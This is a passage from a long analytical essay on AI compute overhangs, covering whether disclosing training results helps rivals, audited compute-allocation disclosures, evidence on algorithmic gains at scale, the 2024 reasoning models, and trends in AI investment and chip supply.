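A rival who sees OpenAI's curve learns that a gain is possible, how large it is and roughly when it came. The first of these may be the most useful. Raschka welcomed the record as confirmation that pretraining hadn't reached a plateau, especially since OpenAI reveals little. A developer who had believed in the plateau might now move researchers and chips back to pretraining. Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, but a company can make faster progress without working harder if it works on the right thing.

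A rival may also be able to infer the source of a gain from its size. Suppose the rival applies the simple scaling law, in which ten times the compute cuts the removable error by 11 percent, and guesses that OpenAI's loss can never fall below 0.4. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then require about a thousand times as much effective compute. If the rival estimates from OpenAI's chips and spending that its physical compute grew only thirtyfold, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 35.

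But the rival doesn't know the true minimum. If it is 0.2, the same fall requires only about 115 times as much effective compute, and methods account for a factor of about four. These inputs are invented, but a real competitor would face the same difficulty. It could infer that OpenAI has better methods without learning what they are or how much they help.

More detail would make the inference easier. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help researchers tell whether OpenAI's progress came from bigger runs or better techniques. It would also give rivals much of what they need to estimate how efficient each generation of OpenAI's methods was, which could help them decide which research to fund.

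Dates are useful too, especially when combined with other public facts. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress included several unnamed models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also guessed that another belonged to Anthropic's Mythos line, based on its timing and high score. An amateur made these inferences from one heavily redacted chart, so a competitor with a team of analysts could presumably learn more.

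Several things limit the harm. OpenAI tested its models on private code, so rivals can't run the same test on their own models to calculate exactly how far behind they are. The leading laboratories also track each other closely and probably already knew much of what gw pieced together from public sources. Even the finding that AI accounted for much of the speedup in Anthropic's research was less secret than it seems, because Amodei had publicly warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors.

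Publishing a measurement can do harm even if every existing rival already knew it, because the people who learn most from it may be outside the leading laboratories. An investor who sees progress accelerate sevenfold might fund a new competitor, and a company that had given up on training its own models might try again. That would increase the number of developers, which is what critics of publication fear most.

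The bare loss record seems unlikely to speed up the leaders much. It points to a promising area of research but reveals no technique, and much of the explanation for the jump was already public. It also gave the public a warning that product launches alone could not have given. Christiano's guess that such information does much more good than harm looks reasonable here. That guess is harder to judge for the evidence Anthropic redacted, since only Anthropic and METR know what a rival could learn from it.

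### Audited disclosure of compute

Both disclosures depended on the companies' own figures. A company that wanted to appear slower than it was could choose a test on which its models did badly, or even train a model to do badly on it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing it, yet could be highly capable.

Larsen and Dean, two of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposed measuring how AI companies divide their compute, which is harder to disguise. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they call for companies to publish these figures in Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures and have an independent auditor check them.

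A company would first log every job run on its chips and the hours of chip time each job used. Depending on the kind of job, the log might also record who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the output went into training. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It would then sort the jobs using AI and human reviewers, estimate how much compute was idle, and publish only the final breakdown of compute use.

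In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for programs that check for misuse and 4 percent for research that adds little capability. Another 7 percent is idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use.

Such a report would give more direct evidence of a compute overhang than any loss curve does. Larsen and Dean also show how the company might divide its chips after shifting them away from capabilities research, with 19 percent for that research and 51 percent for customers. Reversing this shift later could more than triple the compute for capabilities research without the company buying more chips. Outsiders who knew the division and the total number of chips could see that possibility in advance.

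Rivals would learn something about the company's priorities, such as how it divides resources between experiments and customers, but not which experiments it runs. The detailed logs would reveal far more, so the arrangement protects methods only if the auditor keeps the logs secret and the company protects them from theft.

Larsen and Dean designed the disclosures to support pacing, but they think the disclosures would help nearly every plan for slowing AI. If a company agrees to restrict its training or use a less efficient but safer technique, others need to know that it isn't using undeclared chips to break the agreement. They hope verified reports would let a careful company prove its restraint and encourage others to copy it.

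The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that many cases are borderline. For instance, a company could label an experiment on making models follow instructions as safety research, even though it also makes the product more useful. They published the proposal quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

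Their plan avoids one weakness of METR's assessment. METR had to describe the evidence behind its conclusions to explain them, so Anthropic could redact that evidence. A compute auditor would only have to confirm a few percentages that the company had already agreed to publish.

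## Whether a delayed insight produces a larger jump

Publishing a method early prevents a jump only if the jump would otherwise grow with time. Whether it would grow depends on how much the world's supply of chips increases in the meantime and whether the method works better with more chips.

### Catching up or resuming

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts post on overhangs, contrasted laboratories that catch up after a pause with laboratories that merely resume at their old rate. To judge which is closer to the truth, he suggested imagining that someone had done a training run as big as GPT-4's in 2018. If the resulting model would have been only a little weaker than GPT-4, most of the progress since 2018 came from compute, and a laboratory that returns from a pause to a larger stock of chips can catch up quickly. If the model would have been much weaker, the laboratory also needs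 the methods and experience it would have gained during the pause.

In some recent models, developers catch up faster after a pause because compute is assumed to keep growing during it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a trailing developer's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of an agreed pause to 5.7 months after two years of compliance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory also passes later milestones faster after a pause, which lowers total risk in the paper's scenario. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 units of exposure to danger but later avoids 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level. The paper notes that faster catch-up could instead add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, as people who fear an overhang expect.

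*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests the opposite. It treats new methods as the product of experiments, which need compute. If compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A limit on all compute would then leave fewer unused methods to apply when the limit ends.

The forum critic who put the burden of proof on the argument's supporters also doubted that the other inputs would keep growing. The critic argued that a pause would reduce spending on chip research, factories and data centres, and that fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs take years to rebuild and depend on one another. If using up the overhang took as long as a slow takeoff would have, researchers would have just as much time to work with strong models.

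One reader estimated the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, and budgets that doubled every year a factor of 8, so the first run after the pause would be about 32,000 times as large. The hardware figure assumes a new generation every year, but Nvidia released the first of the three, the RTX 5090, more than two years after its predecessor. At one generation every two years, the hardware factor would be 8.

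The reader was more convincing in arguing that people would keep buying chips for video games and for running existing models. Another reader thought a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the problem, because nearly all other research would continue. Since then, running models for customers has become a large business, so demand for chips would probably survive such a ban.

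All these arguments concern pauses in training. Stein-Perlman thought the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to slowing the spread of ideas, and simple arithmetic mostly supports this view.

### The arithmetic of a late insight

Suppose that hardware doubles every year, that an insight makes methods ten times as efficient, and that effective compute, the product of hardware and efficiency, is 1 today. Three cases are possible.

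| When the insight comes into use | Effective compute just before | Just after | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| In three years, after older methods have used the new hardware | 8 | 80 | 10-fold |
| In three years, after the new hardware has stood idle for this purpose | 1 | 80 | 80-fold |

If older methods use new chips as they arrive, publishing an insight early rather than late changes the date of the jump but not its size. A later jump starts from a higher level of capability, where a tenfold gain may be more dangerous, which is a reason to care about the timing.

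The 80-fold jump happens only if the hardware contributed nothing to the capability before the insight arrived. That hardware could still have been in use for something else. For example, a data centre that streams films can start running automated engineers as soon as somebody writes the program.

Ideas also lead to other ideas, which makes complete catch-up less likely. Suppose the tenfold insight would have inspired one further doubling of efficiency in each of the next three years. A world that had the insight from the start would reach 640 units of effective compute by the end. A world that gets it in the third year makes the same tenfold jump, to 80, but still has to discover the further doublings. As in the resuming model, it remains behind.

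Delaying a single insight enlarges the jump only if compute was unused or if the insight is worth more at larger scale. Stein-Perlman's "clearly" is a little strong, since he notes in a footnote that some algorithmic improvements only become worthwhile at larger scales.

### Ideas that work better with more compute

In an influential 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

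Most of the changes tested saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design called an LSTM. Further innovations added less than tenfold, according to an estimate based on other papers. The total is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

The researchers found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, began replacing the LSTM in 2017. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. They extrapolated that its advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and about 352-fold at those of 2023.

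If everyone had used LSTMs until 2023 and then switched to transformers, the jump would have been about four and a half times as large as in 2017. Each year of delay would have made the jump a little under 30 percent larger. At that rate, a three-year delay would turn the tenfold insight in the table into a 21-fold one. This supports the overhang argument, but the effect is much weaker than the effect of idle hardware.

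The figures are rough, partly because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models had many billions. Gundlach and colleagues also used slightly different versions of the Transformer for the two extrapolations, and they acknowledge that LSTMs might perform better with better tuning.

Few insights other than the Transformer reduce the compute needed by a larger factor as models grow. When the same researchers removed several post-2017 improvements from the Transformer, it needed more compute, but by about the same factor at every size. The other exception was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. It made little difference at the scales where researchers had tested the older rule, but by 2023 it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the Transformer and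 Chinchilla account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A researcher with an ordinary improvement therefore has little reason to fear that its effect will grow while it stays secret, though one with an insight like the Transformer has more.

These results also give a rough answer to Stein-Perlman's question about 2018. The post-Transformer improvements studied add up to about a tenfold gain at 2023 compute levels. Leaving aside better data and everything developers do after pretraining, a run with 2018's methods would have performed like a modern run with a tenth of the compute. That handicap is substantial but far too small to prevent most of the catch-up.

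Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had tested a similar idea with two sizes of a small language model. Improvements they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they expected to need more compute made the smaller model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one. The two teams disagree about mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. Sanderson and colleagues classify it as needing scale and estimate its gain at about sevenfold, while Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain.

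Later work has found a new design whose advantage grows with scale, but only slightly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard model with a new design, Untied-Grow. The reducible part of the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1113 for the standard model and −0.1168 for Untied-Grow. The advantage can be measured as how many times more compute the standard model needs to match Untied-Grow. With a thousand times as much compute, that multiple would grow by only about 40 percent.

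Withheld insights could also add up to a large jump if several came into use at once, but their gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold improvement when they combined several changes, whereas multiplying the gains they measured individually would give 21.7-fold. Multiplying gains in effective compute therefore overstates the combined value of withheld insights.

The size of a jump also depends on what other developers are using when the insight arrives. The advantage of a Transformer with mixture of experts over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as budgets rise, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. If a laboratory had kept mixture of experts secret for five years while everyone else used ordinary Transformers, the eventual jump would still have been twofold, though it would have looked much larger on a chart that used the LSTM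 as its baseline.

### Why past insights needed scale

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case that is more favourable to publishing early. In its formula, capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller, so a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to exploit it.

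Suppose that training compute goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 over three years, and an insight raises the quality of the algorithms from 1 to 10. If developers have the insight from the start, capability goes from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. If they get it at the end, capability goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, then jumps to 64. In this case, publishing early replaces an eightfold jump with steady growth.

But the discoverer might not know that the insight was worth publishing. It makes no difference to capability at first, so an experiment would suggest that it is useless. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same problem, and think some valuable ideas might even make small models worse. Laboratories can hardly choose to release such ideas early, though openly publishing apparent failures might help someone else try them later.

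Cunningham and colleagues also question whether ideas have to favor large training runs. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs. There seem to be plenty of these to find, since better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was tiny by 2026 standards, though still far larger than the models in Gundlach's experiments.

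This makes a long cap on training runs look riskier. If researchers spent the cap improving small runs while chips accumulated, some of their methods would also work on large runs, and developers could combine those methods with the extra chips as soon as the cap ended. It doesn't follow that a laboratory should publish a method while developers are still using their chips.

### New software on old machines

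Chess offers a longer record than language models do. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, imitated older computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, could examine. At the speed of an ordinary 1994 PC, the program played about as well as Garry Kasparov, whom IBM beat with a specially built supercomputer in 1997.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the experiment with better measurements of old computers' speed and moved the date to 1997. Real programs on home computers reached that level in about 2006. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, then, chess had a method overhang of up to ten years.

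However, programmers found the missing improvements gradually, and ratings rose fairly steadily instead of making a sudden ten-year jump. A large overhang can be harmless if it takes many separate discoveries to use it up.

The gap between old and new programs also narrowed on very slow computers. In the second experiment, halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 searched lowered its rating by only 14 points at the highest speed, but by 335 at the lowest. Slow machines weakened a neural-network program even more, and some old computers might not have had enough memory to run it. So part of the progress in software depended on better hardware.

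In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment to measure how large that part was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a response by the person who had run the earlier tests, reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer had become only about eight times as fast in that time. The paper attributes 50 to 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms, though only in very fast games.

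If all those improvements had arrived together in 2021, players would have seen a jump equivalent to 32 times as much compute, not 256 times, because the old program could already use the faster computers.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) found something similar in programs that solve logic puzzles. It compared programs from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 with programs from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and the new programs on the old computer did slightly better. Much of the progress therefore came from ideas that would already have worked in 1999. However, the test excluded problems that were far too hard for the old computer or the old programs, so it may have missed ideas that help only at larger scale.

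### Pauses in other technologies

In late 2023, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs from the history of technology, looking for overhangs, in which steady progress pauses because of an outside cause and then rapid growth returns it to the old trend. He found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to showing such a jump. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Progress didn't properly resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first broke the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years but never quite returned to its old trend. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, which may be why nobody had tried a jet engine earlier.

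Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved. He couldn't find comparable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Supporters of nuclear power think looser regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper to build. Nobody expects reactors to become about a million times cheaper, as they would if the industry could return to its 1960s trend.

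He suggested that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and researchers move to other fields, and companies make less of an input after losing a big customer for it. The last reason applies strongly to AI chips but hardly at all to jet engines, since record-breaking cars were never an important market for the engines.

Readers proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the limits ended in 1936. One reader estimated that American aircraft carrier strength rose about eightfold between the start of World War II and 1945, counting a small carrier as 30 percent of a large one. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so each new carrier was also more useful than one from the 1920s would have been.

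Heninger found data on the total weight of each country's navy, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. After consulting a naval historian, he concluded that the figures were unreliable, sometimes off by a factor of ten. The historian also argued that the United States would have built a huge fleet in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties. This seems right, since the war explains why the country built so many ships, and the treaties at most affected which kinds it built.

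Heninger's search is better evidence about bans than about secret ideas. He excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties, which are closer to what happens when nobody has found an insight. One new generation of optical cables required three separate changes before it worked. It arrived later than expected, and capacity then grew fast enough to return to the previous trend. This is an example of a late insight followed by a larger jump. But it is probably better evidence about insights that depend on one another than about waiting, since publishing one of the three changes early would not have produced most of the gain.

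### Who has the insight

People who fear an overhang can't publish an insight that nobody has had yet. They can only search harder for it, and when they find it, every developer who learns of it can make a jump in capability at about the same time. Chess suggests that the jump needn't be large when the missing progress consists of many small ideas, but it could be large if one idea makes a great deal of idle compute useful.

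If one laboratory keeps an insight secret but sells products based on it, its rivals make the later jump, and they reach a level that the public has already seen. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much such secrets matter by comparing 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. It uses a statistical model to separate the effects of training compute, methods shared across the field, and advantages particular to each developer.

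DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. But these advantages mattered most for small models. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Mertens and colleagues therefore doubt that secret methods alone can keep a company ahead. If they are right, a leading laboratory that shared its methods would cause only a modest jump among rivals with similar compute, even if it had kept those methods secret first.

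Their measure of secrets also counts good data and skilled engineering, and it misses insights that a company has not yet used in a released model. They had no data on GPT-4's training compute, so they used a weaker model from Meta to represent the 2023 frontier, which probably makes the later growth in compute look larger than it was. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says secret methods could considerably delay smaller developers in catching up, but predicts that these developers will eventually succeed as long as the field continues to share some progress.

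If many laboratories already have an insight, publishing it hardly changes the frontier, though it may still help small developers.

An insight that one laboratory has but isn't yet using is the most worrying kind, because the public sees no sign of it and the available compute may grow before the laboratory uses it. The reasoning models of 2024 began with an insight of this kind.

### The reasoning models of 2024

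OpenAI's researchers had been confident since mid-2023 that they could train reasoning models, but the company didn't release o1-preview until September 2024 and kept the training method secret. In December it announced a successor, o3, and later said it had trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and described its method. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a language model it had already built. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, about the same as the score of OpenAI's September model. The finished version, R1, scored 79.8 percent.

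*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains some of the best evidence that waiting can make an insight more valuable. It reports that DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models produced longer answers but repeated themselves and didn't get better at competition problems. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. If someone had published it several years earlier, when base models were weaker, it might have achieved very little. By 2024, developers had good base models, and the method quickly made them much better at mathematics.

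Compute was available too. Developers had been using their chips to pretrain models and serve customers, but they used hardly any for this kind of training, and OpenAI could multiply the amount by ten within months. The episode therefore falls between the tenfold and 80-fold cases in the table. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Ho and another researcher estimating that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though reasoning models also cost much more to run.

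It is harder to say how much of the jump came from OpenAI's silence. The compute budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so they would have grown about fivefold in the roughly 14 months between mid-2023 and o1-preview. If OpenAI had announced its early results, other laboratories might have started smaller projects in 2023, and the public might have seen weaker reasoning models first. But OpenAI needed part of those 14 months to make the method work, and nobody knows how well it would have worked on 2023 models.

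The secret lasted much less time once people had seen the result. A budget that grows fourfold a year grows by about 60 percent in four months. So even if none of DeepSeek's new chips had been useful for reasoning in the meantime, OpenAI's refusal to explain o1 could have made DeepSeek's later jump at most about 1.6 times as large.

We can't be sure that seeing o1 helped DeepSeek. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek described the reinforcement learning algorithm it would later use, so it may have been close to the same discovery anyway. Either way, an important method at a leading laboratory stayed exclusive for only a few months after the release of the first product to use it.

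Publication then spread the method further. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce it. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 47 percent on the AIME. Within about three months, another team had reached 60.4 percent with a Qwen base model of the same size. A third team started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and raised its score from 72.6 to 79.7 percent, almost equal to R1's. Others improved 7-billion-parameter models in the same way, so the method depended less on large models once many people were working on it.

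If OpenAI's silence enlarged the jump, most of the effect probably came from the silence before September 2024. OpenAI could instead have shown what its early models could do without publishing how it trained them. This would have warned the public a year earlier. The drawback is that rivals would have started looking for the method sooner, though with less help than if OpenAI had published it.

### Measuring gains at several scales

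To find out whether delay makes an insight more powerful, a laboratory would have to measure the insight's effect at several scales. It could train pairs of models, one with the new method and one without, using 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For each pair, it would calculate how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. If the multiple is about 10 at every scale, delay doesn't enlarge the jump as long as developers keep using their chips. If it rises from 10 to 20 to 40, each hundredfold increase in compute doubles the jump, which strengthens the case for releasing the method early.

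Outsiders can't easily make this measurement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains why it matters for estimates of progress in algorithms, but leaves measurement at the frontier to future work. The largest comparison would be expensive, because someone would have to train a big model with a method known to be worse. Laboratories probably have some of the data already, since they have good reason to test new methods at several model sizes before using them in a major training run.

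Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at multiple scales, which a company could do without describing the method. The company would also have to say how much of its compute it could move to the new method immediately, because even an insight that makes training exactly ten times more efficient at every scale can cause an 80-fold jump if eight times as much compute is already available to use it.

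## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Using an insight early may be worthwhile if progress slows down afterwards, even if the insight would cause no bigger jump by arriving late. Christiano's r is the share of a speed-up that slower progress later offsets, and in 2023 he guessed that it was 0.5 for better agents. Since then, much more evidence has appeared about spending, shortages and research done by AI.

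### What r depends on

A small gain in capability can be measured in days of progress at today's speed. If a one-day gain is k times its original size when AI becomes dangerous, and progress is then q times as fast as today, the gain brings dangerous AI k/q days closer, so r = 1 − k/q.

| What happens to the gain | k | q | Dangerous AI comes sooner by | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of it disappears, because others would have found the same improvements | 0.5 | 1 | half a day | 0.5 |
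| All of it lasts, and progress doubles in speed for unrelated reasons | 1 | 2 | half a day | 0.5 |
| It grows, because better AI is what doubles the speed of progress | 2 | 2 | one day | 0 |
| It grows even more, because it also attracts extra money and researchers | 3 | 2 | a day and a half | −0.5 |

Making easy improvements early slows later progress because k shrinks. Someone who improves agents a year early has an advantage only until others would have made the same improvement. Buying chips early can work the same way. If a laboratory buys next year's planned chip purchases this year, and factories can't make more, its advantage is gone by next year.

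But a chip shortage doesn't give time back for every kind of progress. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result is still useful when chips are scarce, so k may stay near 1. If the shortage halves the speed of progress by the end, q is 0.5, the method brings dangerous AI two days closer, and r is −1. Limits on growth therefore support Christiano's argument when a speed-up only uses up a limited supply sooner, but count against it when the speed-up helps developers get around the limit.

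### Feedback loops and the claim of momentum

Besides feedback loops through revenue, investment, hiring and research tools, Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts describes how impressive systems draw more researchers into the field and how conversations with a chatbot provide data for training its successors. Frightening or unpopular capabilities may instead slow progress by leading companies to hold back or governments to intervene. Stein-Perlman judged that these loops speed up progress on balance but didn't estimate their size.

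Some people think that AI has momentum, so a speed-up now only causes a bigger speed-up later. Christiano, who had come across this claim by 2023, replied that theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed fairly strongly the other way. He admitted that the issue wasn't completely straightforward, but said he hadn't really seen anyone lay out the case for momentum.

If the only feedback is that better AI speeds up progress, a one-day gain brings all later progress forward by one day, so r is 0. This is already bad for the overhang argument, because slower progress later doesn't give back any of that day. The value of r falls below zero only if the gain brings in more money, people or research help than an ordinary day of progress would.

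A popular product can speed up later progress by attracting investment. ChatGPT, for example, made a great impression even though Christiano thought it was only modestly better than the model before it. Suppose a launch moves capability forward by one day, but the money it attracts brings dangerous AI fourteen days closer. Then r is −13. Publishing a neglected method in a research paper could have a positive r, while releasing it in a product that makes investors notice it could have a very negative one. This is a problem for OpenAI's version of the argument, which relies on launching products.

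### How investment responded to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In the 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones warned that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times as large at companies like Google and Facebook within months. That didn't happen. Nine months later, Jones still thought companies could afford vastly bigger projects, but said persuading them to pay was apparently much harder than expected.

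*Scaling hypothesis revisited*, on the essayist Gwern's website, reports that about two years after GPT-3, several organizations had trained their own versions, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and DeepMind and Google Brain were making scaling a priority. So a detailed paper and limited access to the model were enough to attract competitors, but the enormous investment came later.

The table uses figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* to show capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. The 2026 figure must include some estimates because the year isn't over.

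| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so the rise in 2021 and 2022 is little evidence of GPT-3's effect. The flat total for 2023 hides growth in AI spending. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Big companies probably paid for some of those chips by cutting other investments.

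Most of the 2025 total came from four companies. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) puts spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, the same four expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. They had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and Amazon and Alphabet both expected to spend considerably more in 2027.

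Spending has also grown steadily, at 70 percent a year according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the group's February 2026 projection for first-quarter spending was $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. These figures show no sign that the early burst of investment reduced later investment.

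Epoch AI found that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, then about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. This slowdown fits Christiano's argument, but if the surge had come at the expense of later growth, growth should have fallen below its earlier rate for a while. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. The two sources measure different things, but together they suggest that growth returned to something like its earlier rate after the surge.

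### What the boom does not reveal about causes

The spending record shows that AI progress attracted money. It doesn't show that any particular publication or product caused the boom, and r concerns the effect of a single publication or product.

Christiano raised this problem when he and Habryka argued about ChatGPT. He asked how much of the investment in AI people would credit to OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest or the surprising effectiveness of the Transformer. He thought Habryka's way of assigning credit would give each of these so large a share that the shares added up to far more than the total investment. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

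Christiano later pointed out that large individual effects are less implausible than they look, because independent effects partly cancel. Suppose that 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Their combined effect would typically be $100 billion rather than $1 trillion, because the squares of the effects add up (100 × 10² = 100²). So ChatGPT could have had the $10 billion effect that Habryka had proposed even if many other events had effects just as big.

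Christiano also suggested asking how many dollars of investment an event brings forward, and by how long. If investors put in an extra $10 billion one year and $10 billion less the next, the event only changed the timing. If later investment doesn't fall, the event added money. Only money that investors bring forward supports a positive r. Habryka thought a dollar drawn in by ChatGPT would shorten timelines three to five times as much as an average dollar in AI, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

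Suppose nobody had released a successful chatbot until a year after ChatGPT. If investment simply follows products, hyperscalers would have spent $416 billion in 2026, the amount they actually spent in 2025. But people would have first noticed AI when models were better and chips cheaper, so investors might have hurried to catch up. If they had made up half the resulting shortfall by 2026, spending would have been about $600 billion. Both scenarios are compatible with the boom that actually happened.

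### Limits on chips, power and money

Christiano expected growth to slow considerably once laboratories had bought all the available chips and had to wait for factories to make more. Laboratories didn't reach that point as soon as his example suggested. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later.

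The record for the most powerful AI data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Christiano's example is read as a forecast that scaling would become hard within a year or two of 2023, it was wrong. He also expected companies to scale up by another five orders of magnitude distressingly quickly, which looks more accurate so far.

Several limits did appear, and companies overcame some of them. In 2023, the tightest limit was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one chip. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month at the end of that year and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. In 2024 and 2025, the most common constraint was electricity for data centres. By 2026 it was the chips themselves, according to *American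 AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The chip shortage may be harder to overcome. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. They had lost money by expanding too much after the pandemic and feared repeating the mistake. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. CNAS says customers have reserved all of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips through 2028, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought shortages could last until 2030.

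AI companies have grown quickly by outbidding smartphone makers for space in existing factories. They can do this only once, and AI already accounts for most demand for the standard type of working memory. Leading laboratories can also make a one-time gain by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their supply grows a third faster than the world total. They reach about 80 percent within five years, and after that their growth depends on how fast the total grows.

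Money could then become the main limit. Spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If the laboratories could not take a larger share of that spending, the total would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing fourfold annually. From $1 trillion, it would exceed $8 trillion after three years, roughly 7 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

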